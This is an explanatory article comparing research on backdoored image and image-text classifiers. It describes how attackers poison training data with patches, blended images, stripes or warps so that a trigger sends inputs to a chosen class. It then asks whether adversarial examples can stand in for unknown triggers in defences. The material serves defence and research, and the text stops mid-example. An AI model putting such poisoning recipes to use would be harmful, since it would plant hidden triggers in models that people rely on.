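# Adversarial examples of a backdoored model used as stand-ins for its trigger

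## Backdoors, adversarial examples and the problem of removing an unknown trigger

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into it. When an image has a particular pattern or distortion, called the trigger, the classifier returns a class that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class, whatever the image shows. Someone who downloads such a model usually knows neither the trigger nor the target class. Measuring accuracy on ordinary images doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the model classifies those normally.

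An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which the model misclassifies. In 2022 researchers reported that a backdoored model assigns its adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class far more often than chance would suggest. Anyone who has the model can compute adversarial examples without knowing the trigger, so a defender might use them in place of the missing triggered images. Several defences rely on this substitution, which works better for some attacks than for others.

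### Planting a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack on a user who pays an outside party to train a model or downloads a finished one. The attacker stamps a small white square in the bottom right corner of some traffic-sign photographs, relabels those copies as one target class, such as "speed limit 50", and trains the network as usual. The network now has to label plain stop signs "stop" and stop signs with the square "speed limit 50". Only the square distinguishes the two, so the network learns to associate it with the target class.

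Wang, Yao and colleagues built such a model for *Neural Cleanse* (2019), using GTSRB, a German set of traffic signs in 43 classes. Their trigger was a 4 by 4 pixel square on 32 by 32 pixel images, and poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data in their experiments of this type. The model assigned 97.4% of test images with the trigger to the target class. It classified 96.51% of ordinary signs correctly, against 96.83% for a model without a backdoor, a gap too small to make a user suspicious. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their model read it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

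Five attacks recur in the research on removing backdoors. The one just described, which pastes a fixed patch at a fixed place, is now called BadNets.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blend attack, which mixes a whole second picture $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the image $x$, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ with a small $\alpha$. In a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images, 115 poisoned images could be enough for an attack success rate above 80%.

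SIG (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019, *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*) uses faint sinusoidal stripes as its trigger. It adds $\Delta\sin(2\pi jf/m)$ to every pixel in column $j$ of an image $m$ columns wide, where $\Delta$ sets the strength of the stripes and $f$ their number. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so inspecting the data won't reveal any mislabelled images. Because the labels are correct, the network is less likely to rely on the signal, and the attacker has to poison more images. In the paper's digit experiments, which used a brightness ramp instead of stripes, the attack weakened quickly once less than a fifth of the target class carried the signal.

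The input-aware attack gives every image its own trigger. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) train a second network alongside the classifier to produce a pattern for each image. During training, they also paste patterns onto the wrong images and keep the correct labels, so that a trigger made for one image does not work on another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the matching trigger worked on 99.32% of test images, and the classifier got 88.16% right when the trigger belonged to another image.

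*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) triggers the backdoor by warping the image slightly along a smooth displacement field, rather than adding a pattern. Forty people who had learned how the attack works still misjudged 28% of the images when asked to tell real traffic signs from warped ones, compared with at most 7.7% for the older attacks in the same test. The attack uses the same field for every image, but the pixel changes differ because warping shifts edges, and every photograph has its edges in different places.

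An attacker also decides where triggered images should go. Write $f(x;\theta')$ for the class that a backdoored model with weights $\theta'$ assigns to image $x$, and $y$ for the true class. In an all-to-one attack there is a single target class $l$, and in an all-to-all attack the target depends on the true class:

$$\text{all-to-one: } f(\mathrm{Trigger}(x);\theta') = l \qquad\qquad \text{all-to-all: } f(\mathrm{Trigger}(x);\theta') = y+1$$

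with the last class wrapping round to the first. The all-to-all version asks more of the network, which must recognise the object as well as the trigger. WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 drops from 99.55% to 93.36% when Nguyen and Tran switch to it.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Adversarial examples need no attacker at training time. Ordinary classifiers have them too. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, an untargeted adversarial example is $x+r$, where the perturbation $r$ solves

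$$\max_{r}\; L(x+r,\,y;\,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|r\|_p\le\epsilon,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^d .$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which training reduces and which is large when the model gives the true class little probability. The perturbation budget is $\epsilon$, and the norm $p$ determines how the change is measured. With $\ell_\infty$, the budget limits the change to each pixel separately, and with $\ell_2$ it limits the length of the whole change. The last condition keeps the $d$ pixel values within the valid range. The formula includes only the true class, so the attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. The formula for a targeted attack would specify which wrong class the model should predict.

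The usual way to attack this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget it runs like this:

1. Start from $x$, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss.
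3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project back: if a pixel has drifted more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, return it to the edge of the allowed range, and clip it to a valid colour.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In one line, with $\mathcal S$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ for the projection,

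$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\bigl(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\bigr).$$

A single step of size $\epsilon$ from $x$ gives an older and weaker method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

PGD is not guaranteed to reach the highest loss within the budget. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were similar, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. An image therefore has many adversarial perturbations that raise the loss by about the same amount but point in unrelated directions. Their models had no backdoors, but the result makes it more plausible that a backdoor could influence which of those directions PGD finds.

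A backdoor trigger is planted deliberately and usually works on many images, whereas PGD exploits an unintended flaw and tailors its perturbation to one image. The number of images a perturbation works on doesn't always distinguish the two, however. Gu and colleagues pointed to universal adversarial perturbations, each of which fools an honestly trained model on many different images, and each trigger in the input-aware attack works on only one image.

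### Measuring a defence

Four percentages do most of the work in this literature.

| Measure | Test images | Counts the share that the model sends to | Defender wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | triggered images | the target class | low |
| Clean accuracy (ACC) | ordinary images | the true class | high |
| Recovery accuracy | triggered images | the true class | high |
| Adversarial accuracy | adversarial examples | the true class | high |

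For ASR, testers normally leave out images whose true class is the target class, since the model would be right to put them there.

Recovery accuracy matters because a low ASR can make a defence look better than it is. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, points out that the two figures can sum to at most 100%. Any shortfall is the share of triggered images that the model now assigns to a class that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. A repaired model with an ASR of 2% and a recovery accuracy of 60% still misclassifies 38% of triggered images in this way.

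The names for recovery accuracy and adversarial accuracy are easy to confuse. Papers on backdoors often shorten recovery accuracy to R-ACC, while other papers use RACC for adversarial accuracy. The full term "robust accuracy" is ambiguous too. *BackdoorBench* uses it for triggered images that get their original class back, while *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses it in discussing resistance to adversarial examples. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls recovery accuracy "poisoned accuracy", and Wang and colleagues call triggered images "adversarial inputs". It is safest to check which images were used in the test, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

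### Reconstructing the trigger

Before 2022 the obvious way to remove an unknown trigger was to find out what it was. Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts from the thought that a backdoor is a shortcut: if a small square sends every image to "speed limit 50", then the smallest change that sends every image there is unusually small. The method describes a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ of colours and a mask $m$, with values from 0 to 1, that sets how far the pattern covers each pixel. Putting it on an image gives $A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$. For each class $y_t$ in turn, the defender then solves

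$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\bigl(y_t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\bigr)+\lambda\,|m|\qquad\text{for } x\in X$$

over a set $X$ of clean images, with $f$ here standing for the model's predicted probabilities. The first term rewards a pattern that sends the images to $y_t$, and the second keeps the mask small. This yields one candidate per class. If one mask is far smaller than the rest, by a test based on the median deviation, the defender takes that class for the target class and its candidate for the trigger.

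Removal is then straightforward. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data, put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one more pass. On the traffic signs, ASR fell from 97.4% to 0.14% and clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The same further training on clean images alone left ASR at 95.69%, and above 93% on all four of their models with a patch backdoor. A little more ordinary training therefore barely weakens a backdoor of this type. The drop in ASR came from showing the model images that set off the backdoor, together with their correct labels.

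All of this depends on reconstructing the trigger. The search has to run once per class, which took 5.2 hours for a face recogniser with 1,283 people, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut. On the traffic signs, when the trigger was a square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, its reconstruction no longer stood out from the candidates for classes without a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that the search can also find working "triggers" for classes with no backdoor, including a pattern for the class "airplane" that resembles an airplane.

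A reconstruction may also differ from the real trigger, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that removal then works much less well. The evidence in Neural Cleanse is more mixed. In one face recognition model, the attacker had tuned the trigger to particular neurons, and the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the original and sat elsewhere in the image. Switching off the neurons that the reconstruction activated cut the reconstruction's success rate to 10.1% but left the original trigger's at 87.3%. Further training with the same reconstruction lowered the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%. However, training on clean images alone lowered it to 10.91%, so this model was easy to repair anyway.

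Triggers that change from image to image are a deeper problem, because the optimization looks for one $m$ and one $\Delta$ that work on all of $X$. Against the input-aware attack, such a small pair may not exist, since the attacker has trained the model so that a trigger from one image fails on the next. Warping does not fit the form either, because pasting fixed colours over a photograph cannot bend it. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that reconstruction methods assume a static pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change of image style. All-to-all attacks break another assumption, stated in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), that the trigger sends images from any class to the same target.

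The experiments support the argument, with one exception. Neural Cleanse classified both the input-aware and the WaNet models as clean. But when Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet in the simplest way, on clean and warped images only, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. The network had learned pixel artefacts of the warping, and a few scattered dots were enough to trigger the backdoor. To pass the test, they had to add images with randomly altered warps and correct labels, which forced the network to learn the specific warp they wanted. Reconstruction evidently finds whatever shortcut the network has learned, which need not be the one the attacker intended. These tests measured only detection, and not how much of the backdoor would survive if a defender trained against the patterns that Neural Cleanse did find.

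### A stand-in for the trigger

The control experiment in Neural Cleanse suggests that a defender doesn't need the original trigger. The defender needs correctly labeled images that activate the backdoor, and reconstructing the trigger is only one way to get them. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the backdoored model's untargeted adversarial examples. If the model tends to assign these to the target class, they may be activating the backdoor, in which case the defender can train the model to classify them correctly.

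Using adversarial examples as stand-ins for the trigger avoids the assumption that makes Neural Cleanse fail, which is that one pattern fits every image. PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image, and it doesn't require guessing the target class or searching each class separately. The method depends on the perturbation exploiting the backdoor. If it exploits an ordinary weakness of the network instead, the extra training may well make the model more robust to small perturbations but leave the trigger working.

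## Which class the adversarial examples of a backdoored model reach

The simplest way to check whether adversarial examples exploit the backdoor is to run untargeted attacks on the backdoored model and count how many of the results fall in each class. If the perturbations exploit only ordinary weaknesses, the backdoor's target class should receive no more of them than it would in a model without a backdoor. A higher count is not proof that they exploit the backdoor, because a perturbation can push an image into the target class without using it. But if the count is no higher, there is little reason to expect adversarial examples to work as stand-ins for the trigger.

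Earlier work had used adversarial perturbations to detect backdoored models. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares perturbations computed for single images with universal ones. In a backdoored model, both can exploit the same shortcut to the target class and then activate similar features. In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) found that a perturbation computed for one image transfers to other images more readily in a backdoored model than in a clean one. Mu and colleagues also mention a 2020 defence that deliberately plants a "trapdoor" in a model and catches adversarial examples because their features resemble the trapdoor's.

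### The original count

Mu and colleagues sampled 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran untargeted attacks on a clean model and on models backdoored with WaNet, using each of the ten classes in turn as the backdoor's target. The clean model's adversarial examples were spread about evenly over the classes. In the backdoored models, at least 40% were classified as the target class, whichever class that was, compared with the 11% or so expected if the nine wrong classes were equally likely.

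Changing the target class makes this result much more convincing. Even without a backdoor, a classifier's adversarial examples can reach some wrong classes more often than others, and a tester who planted only one target might pick such a class by accident. Here the class reached most often changed whenever the target did, which a fixed bias in the network or the data can't explain.

The all-to-all attack makes that explanation even less likely. Under this attack, the adversarial version of a cat should be classified as the next class, deer, and that of a ship as a truck. Mu and colleagues report that the most frequent predictions followed this rule too. They found the same agreement with Blend and SIG, and on the traffic signs of GTSRB, where their chart shows 15 of the 43 classes. They give no separate percentages for these cases. A class can be the most frequent of 43 with far less than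 40% of the predictions, so the figure for WaNet on CIFAR-10 shouldn't be assumed to hold for them.

In the 2024 follow-up, Niu and colleagues added larger photographs from ImageNet and varied the adversarial attack. The preference for the target class held under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and with both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack. Unlike PGD, C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. If its adversarial examples also land in the target class, the border of that class must lie unusually close to ordinary images of other classes.

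Mu and colleagues say they set the perturbation budget "adaptively", with different values for each backdoor attack, but they don't list the values. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used can't tune the budget to it. The 40% may therefore be higher than one fixed budget would give, and the paper doesn't show how quickly it falls when the budget changes.

### What the feature distances leave open

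Mu and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples resemble triggered images in the network's features, which are the output of the last convolutional layer. The final layer turns these features into one score per class. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the $\ell_2$ distance between the features of the triggered image and those of an adversarial example, both for adversarial examples made on a clean model and for those made on the backdoored one.

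| Backdoor attack | Distance, examples made on the clean model | Distance, examples made on the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 135.91 | 78.18 |
| Blend | 124.22 | 75.09 |
| Input-aware | 40.42 | 28.66 |
| WaNet | 48.13 | 15.85 |

The distance shrinks in all four cases, and for WaNet it falls to a third. Mu and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and triggered images activate the same neurons, and they support this with a theorem about linear classifiers.

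The average feature distance between adversarial examples and triggered images could shrink even if no perturbation involved the backdoor. The final layer is linear, so an image gets a label only if its features give that class the highest score, and training tends to pack the features of each class together. Images that the network gives the same label therefore tend to have similar features. The backdoored model assigns the target class to nearly all triggered images and to at least 40% of its adversarial examples, compared with about a tenth of the adversarial examples for the clean model.

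A t-SNE plot in the same paper fits this simpler reading. t-SNE maps the features to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. Most of the adversarial examples lie on the same band as the triggered images, but so do ordinary images of the target class. Niu and colleagues explain that adversarial and triggered images have similar features because both move toward the target class.

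The missing control is the distance from triggered images to ordinary photographs of the target class. If adversarial examples are no closer to the triggered images than those photographs are, the similarity reflects the class and is not evidence about the backdoor. A tester could also compare the images at earlier layers, where the network's representations are not yet organized by class.

The comparison with the clean model is hard to interpret whichever network computes the features. Mu and colleagues write a single function for the features of all the images. If this function is the backdoored network, a perturbation made for the clean model may not fool it, and the image then keeps the features of its true class. If each example's features come from the network it was made for, the distances are between features of two separately trained networks, whose internal coordinates need not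 correspond.

Niu and colleagues used a different comparison but left out the same control. They measured how far the backdoored model's adversarial examples lie from the triggered images and from the clean model's adversarial examples. The distances were 0.90 and 2.64 for WaNet on CIFAR-10, and 0.87 and 1.18 for BadNets on GTSRB. These values are on a quite different scale from those of 2022, so they can't count as a repeat of the earlier measurement.

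### A ResNet-18 without the preference

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, did the same kind of count and got the opposite result. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, always with class 0 ("airplane") as the target. They trained a separate model for each of four backdoor attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the input-aware attack), then ran untargeted PGD on each model with 20 steps of 2/255 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

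PGD fooled these models on most images, but the adversarial examples were spread over many classes, and the target class was among the least frequent. In the WaNet model, only 1.03% of the adversarial examples were classified as the target class.

When Abad and colleagues aimed PGD at the backdoor's target class, with the same budget and number of steps, it succeeded on 99.07% of images in the WaNet model and 98.18% in the BadNets model, but only 22.34% in the input-aware model. These figures can't establish that the perturbations used the backdoor, because targeted attacks often succeed on undefended classifiers whichever class the attacker picks. Abad and colleagues make the same point, and they designed their search for alternative triggers partly to distinguish perturbations that use the backdoor from ordinary adversarial ones.

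They explain the result by saying that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest decision boundary, while the region that belongs to the backdoor is not near for most images. This describes PGD loosely, since it keeps raising the loss after the first mistake. The gradient does show why classes that the model already considers likely have an advantage. Write $z_j$ for the score of class $j$ and $p_j$ for the probability that the model gives it. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

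$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,\nabla_x\,(z_j-z_y).$$

Each step of the attack moves the image toward every wrong class, weighted by that class's current probability. If "dog" is the most likely wrong class for an image of a cat, the first step leads mostly toward "dog", which raises its probability and therefore its weight in the next step. For the backdoor's target class to win from a low starting probability, its score has to rise very steeply in some direction. A backdoor may create such a direction, but the attack may still reach a class that the model ordinarily confuses with the true one.

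This test is also incomplete, because Abad and colleagues show the class counts only for backdoored models and a single target class. How often "airplane" comes up in a comparable clean model is therefore unknown. A share of 1.03% is too small to include a surplus like the one Mu and colleagues found, but it could include a small one if the clean share were even lower. The share is also oddly far below the 11% of an even spread, and the nearest-boundary explanation doesn't account for why this class in particular should be so far away.

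### Vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a different type of network. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them. It also has an extra slot, the class token, which collects information from the whole image and which the network uses to make its prediction. The researchers downloaded backdoored models from BackdoorBench, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned and class 0 as the target, and ran PGD from ordinary images for five steps under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

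Their models include three attacks beyond the five introduced so far. SSBA uses a neural network to hide a faint pattern that differs from image to image. BPP reduces the number of colour levels. TrojanNN uses a patch that the attacker has tuned to activate particular neurons. The following figures show the share of adversarial examples that reached the target class on CIFAR-10, calculated from the counts in their appendix, out of 3,200 images per model.

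| Backdoor attack | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 11.4% | 34.7% | 37.6% |
| BPP | 32.2% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| BadNets | 14.2% | 14.8% | 19.6% |
| Blend | 21.0% | 18.3% | 19.5% |
| SSBA | 16.8% | 17.0% | 15.9% |
| TrojanNN | 18.3% | 19.9% | 17.8% |

With 10% poisoning, WaNet comes close to the 40% that Mu and colleagues reported. The shares for Blend, SSBA and TrojanNN also exceed 11% but barely change with the poisoning rate, as would be expected if "airplane" were simply a common mistake for these networks. Counts for a clean transformer would show whether it is, but the researchers give none.

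CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so an even spread would put about 1% of adversarial examples in each wrong class. At 10% poisoning, 41.5% reached the target class in the BPP model, 7.6% in the BadNets model and 4.0% in the WaNet model. But some other classes received similar shares in the BadNets and WaNet models. Only 2 of 3,200 reached the target class in the SSBA model, and none did in the model backdoored with the input-aware attack. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the preference for the target class is largely confined to data sets with few classes and mostly does not hold for visible triggers.

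Given the result for BPP, the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 2,224 of 3,200 adversarial examples (69.5%) reached the target in the SSBA model with 10% poisoning, but only 123 (3.8%) did in the model with 5% poisoning. The trigger worked almost equally well in both, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.3% at 10% poisoning and 98.9% at 5%. ASR is evidently a poor guide to whether PGD will find the backdoor. There was only one model for each setting, so the difference could come from the poisoning rate or from chance differences between training runs.

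Karayalçin and colleagues then tested whether the examples that reached the target got there through the backdoor, which the last-layer distances had left open. They knew the triggers, so at each layer $l$ they could average the change that the trigger makes in the network's activations:

$$r^l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(x_{t,i}^{\,l}-x_i^{\,l}\bigr).$$

Here $x_i^l$ stands for the activations of an ordinary image and $x_{t,i}^l$ for those of its triggered copy. Adding this "trigger direction" to the activations of ordinary CIFAR-10 images moved 96.5% of the images to the target class on average. Removing the direction from the weights cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.6% to 0.3%.

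For every adversarial example they measured the cosine similarity between the trigger direction and the change that PGD had made in the class token. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. They compared examples that reached the target class with examples that went elsewhere in the same model. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, the averages were:

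| Backdoor attack | Layer 7, reached target | Layer 7, went elsewhere | Layer 11, reached target | Layer 11, went elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| WaNet | 0.72 | −0.18 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| BadNets | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.02 |

For BPP and WaNet, the examples that reached the target already followed the trigger direction in the middle of the network. For BadNets, the examples' similarity to that direction rose only near the end, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute mostly to the predicted class. The same effect could have produced the feature distances of Mu and colleagues, and it makes similarity in the last layer weak evidence.

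The comparison also left out ordinary photographs of the target class. The BadNets model partly makes up for this, because its adversarial examples reached the target class without the similarity in the middle layers. The SSBA model with the 69.5% rate on Tiny-ImageNet behaved like BPP, with an average similarity of 0.81 at layer 6. So there is good evidence that untargeted PGD can find the backdoor itself for these attacks.

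Even WaNet's adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 varied widely, with some following the trigger direction closely and others pointing away from it. In the model where 37.6% of examples reached the target class, their average similarity to that direction at layer 7 was only 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.49. When nearly 40% of examples reach the target class, many may therefore get there by other means, and a defender who trains on them would be mixing backdoor removal with ordinary adversarial training.

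The researchers also ran PGD for 15 steps from triggered images. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, 60% to 71% of the images returned to their true class for BadNets, Blend, WaNet and SSBA. On CIFAR-100, the range was 21% to 32% for six attacks. The paper's figures for TrojanNN on CIFAR-100 conflict, with 47.6% in one table and 156 of 3,200 in another.

In these runs, the change made by PGD pointed against the trigger direction. At layer 7 of the CIFAR-10 WaNet model, the average similarity between the two was −0.81 for images that returned to their true class and −0.75 for those that moved to another class. PGD seems to cancel the trigger's effect inside the network in both cases, which fits a 2025 report that triggered images take more steps to change class. For BadNets, the similarity was strongly negative only in the late layers, where leaving the target class would by itself make it somewhat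 negative.

### Image-text models

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in one shared space. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class and picking the closest. The researchers planted six backdoors in the public model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, all with "mushroom" as the target. Four were BadNets, Blend, SIG and WaNet. The other two were BadEncoder, which alters a pretrained image encoder directly, and BadCLIP, which optimizes its trigger for CLIP's combination of image and text.

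They used AdvCLIP to produce one universal perturbation and added the same perturbation to each of 50,000 pictures. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they calculated how many more pictures the model assigned to it with the perturbation than without, and took the class with the largest increase as the target.

"Mushroom" came first in all six models, but the size of the gain varied greatly, as the table shows. The last two columns give the attack success rate (ASR) before any defence and after Sun and colleagues trained the model on the universal perturbation in place of a trigger.

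| Backdoor attack | Gain of "mushroom" (points) | Next class and its gain (points) | ASR before | ASR after training on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 97.23 | agaric, 2.13 | 98.36% | 54.33% |
| Blend | 61.06 | doormat, 4.76 | 96.35% | 89.92% |
| BadNets | 39.93 | echidna, 23.28 | 87.73% | 23.24% |
| SIG | 37.40 | agaric, 17.59 | 82.57% | 58.91% |
| WaNet | 26.38 | agaric, 25.99 | 96.18% | 25.74% |
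| BadEncoder | 4.20 | pillow, 0.58 | 80.13% | 67.13% |

An agaric is a kind of mushroom, so its gains support the finding. The echidna's gains are harder to explain, but a universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every picture, so it may concentrate predictions on a few classes even without a backdoor. Echidna, ocarina, chain mail and switch all gain in several of the models, which suggests that the models inherited a preference for these classes from the original CLIP. Sun and colleagues subtract the predictions on unaltered pictures, but this doesn't remove such preferences, and they give no class counts for a clean CLIP under the same perturbation. The count also covers only one target. Their defence provides some indirect support for the finding, because it starts by identifying the target and also worked against BadCLIP when the target was "banana", "lemon" or "ski".

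The features in the BadCLIP model looked quite different from those that Mu and colleagues described. Triggered pictures formed a cluster separate from ordinary pictures of mushrooms, and the adversarial examples lay far from that cluster. Both the triggered pictures and the adversarial examples were still closer to the text for "mushroom" than to the text for their true class. CLIP assigns each picture the class whose text is nearest, so pictures with very different features can get the same class. Sun and colleagues infer that adversarial perturbations exploit a weakness that the backdoor created, without imitating the trigger.

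If *InverTune* is right, a high share of target-class predictions doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples are good stand-ins for the trigger, and its repair experiment is consistent with this. For the Blend attack, a universal perturbation raised the share of predictions for the target class, "mushroom", by 61 points, yet training on it left the attack success rate (ASR) at 89.92%. For WaNet, the increase was less than half as large, but the same training lowered ASR to 25.74%. *InverTune* therefore uses the adversarial step only to find the target class, then reconstructs a trigger for that class and retrains the neurons that respond to it. This lowered the average ASR in the comparison to 0.13%, against 53.21% with the universal perturbation. A perturbation fitted to each image might work better than a universal one, so the result doesn't rule out the substitution that Mu and colleagues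 proposed.

### Why the counts disagree

The studies differ in nearly every part of the set-up.

| Study | Model and data | Triggers | Norm and budget | Steps | Share reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Pre-activation ResNet-18; CIFAR-10, GTSRB | WaNet for the 40% figure; also Blend, SIG | norm not specified; budget set per attack, values not given | not given | at least 40% |
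| Niu and colleagues | the same, plus ResNet-18 on ImageNet classes | BadNets, Blend, SIG, WaNet and others | $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$; values not given | not given (PGD and C&W) | over 40% in the main example |
| Abad and colleagues | ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet; CIFAR-10 | BadNets, Blend, WaNet, input-aware | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 20 | among the lowest; 1.03% for WaNet |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | ViT-B/16; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | WaNet, SSBA, TrojanNN; on some data also BadNets, Blend, BPP, input-aware | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 5 from ordinary images, 15 from triggered ones | 11% to 59% on CIFAR-10; 0% to 70% elsewhere |
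| Sun and colleagues | CLIP with ResNet-50; ImageNet classes | BadNets, Blend, SIG, WaNet, BadEncoder, BadCLIP | one universal perturbation; budget not given | not given | gain of 4 to 97 points |

The two most directly comparable studies both used PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 models with a WaNet backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that 1.03% of the adversarial examples reached the target class, while Karayalçin and colleagues found up to 37.6%. Both studies used the same norm, budget, target class and number of classes, so none of these explains the gap.

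The strength of the backdoor might explain why adversarial examples of Abad and colleagues' WaNet ResNet-18 showed no preference for the target class. Its trigger worked on only 60.29% of images, compared with 99.50% in Mu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, and a weakly learned warp gives PGD less to exploit. The transformer results partly support this explanation, since the share of WaNet adversarial examples that reached the target class fell to 11.4% at the lowest poisoning rate. But Abad and colleagues' BadNets model also showed no preference, even though its trigger worked on 97.30% of images.

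The backdoored ResNet-18 models of Abad and colleagues were also less accurate. They classified about 79% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.15% for the WaNet model of Mu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Abad and colleagues replaced only the final layer of a network built for large photographs. The standard ResNet-18 shrinks its input by a factor of 32, which reduces a CIFAR-10 image to a single cell before the final layer. If a model often confuses cats with dogs, PGD can cause many ordinary mistakes with small changes to the image, and by the gradient formula it is pulled most strongly toward these mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same network to different accuracies.

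Starting from pretrained weights probably doesn't remove the preference by itself, because Sun and colleagues also backdoored a pretrained model and found large gains. The studies also used different numbers of PGD steps, 5 in one and 20 in the other. More steps could move an image deeper into the first wrong class it enters or on into another, but neither study reports the counts after each step.

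For triggers that people can see, the norm and budget matter more. A white patch on a mid-grey background changes each pixel value by about 127/255, so PGD limited to 8/255 cannot reproduce it. Blending in a second picture at a strength of 0.2 can change a value by up to 51/255. An $\ell_2$ budget allows large changes to a few pixels. A 3 by 3 patch of this kind has an $\ell_2$ length of about 2.6, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives about 1.7. An $\ell_2$ attack with a generous budget could therefore reproduce a patch that an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 can't. The $\ell_\infty$ limit may be why BadNets and Blend did poorly in the two studies that fixed one. Niu and colleagues report that the preference also holds under $\ell_\infty$, but without their budgets we can't tell whether the results conflict.

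Trigger size can't explain everything, since a perturbation can activate the backdoor without looking like the trigger. It also doesn't explain why BPP's share on CIFAR-10 rose to 59.3% and then fell to 20.5% as the attacker poisoned more images. In several models, the target class received far fewer adversarial examples than an even spread would give it. It received 1.03% for WaNet in the ResNet-18 and none for the input-aware attack in a CIFAR-100 transformer. Without counts from matching clean models, it is unclear whether the backdoor pushed examples away from that class or whether they seldom went there anyway.

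## Why a perturbation might follow the trigger

The conflicting counts leave open the more basic question of why an untargeted attack, which uses no information about the trigger, would ever find it. A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how this can happen and when it doesn't.

### A three-class example

Describe an image by four numbers. The first three, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are evidence for classes 0, 1 and 2. The fourth, $t$, is the amount of trigger in the image, which is zero for every ordinary image. A backdoored model computes one score per class,

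$$z_0=2a+4t,\qquad z_1=2b,\qquad z_2=2c,$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. Class 0 is the attacker's target.

An ordinary image of class 1 with $b=1$ and the other three numbers at zero has scores of 0, 2 and 0, so the model classifies it correctly. Adding the trigger at full strength ($t=1$) raises $z_0$ to 4, and the model predicts class 0. The term $4t$ is zero on ordinary images, so measuring clean accuracy can't reveal it.

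PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget perturbs the trigger-free image along the gradient of the loss. Classes 0 and 2 start with equal probabilities, so by the gradient formula given earlier, this direction is proportional to $(2,-4,2,4)$ in $(a,b,c,t)$. A step of length 0.6 gives the second row of this table.

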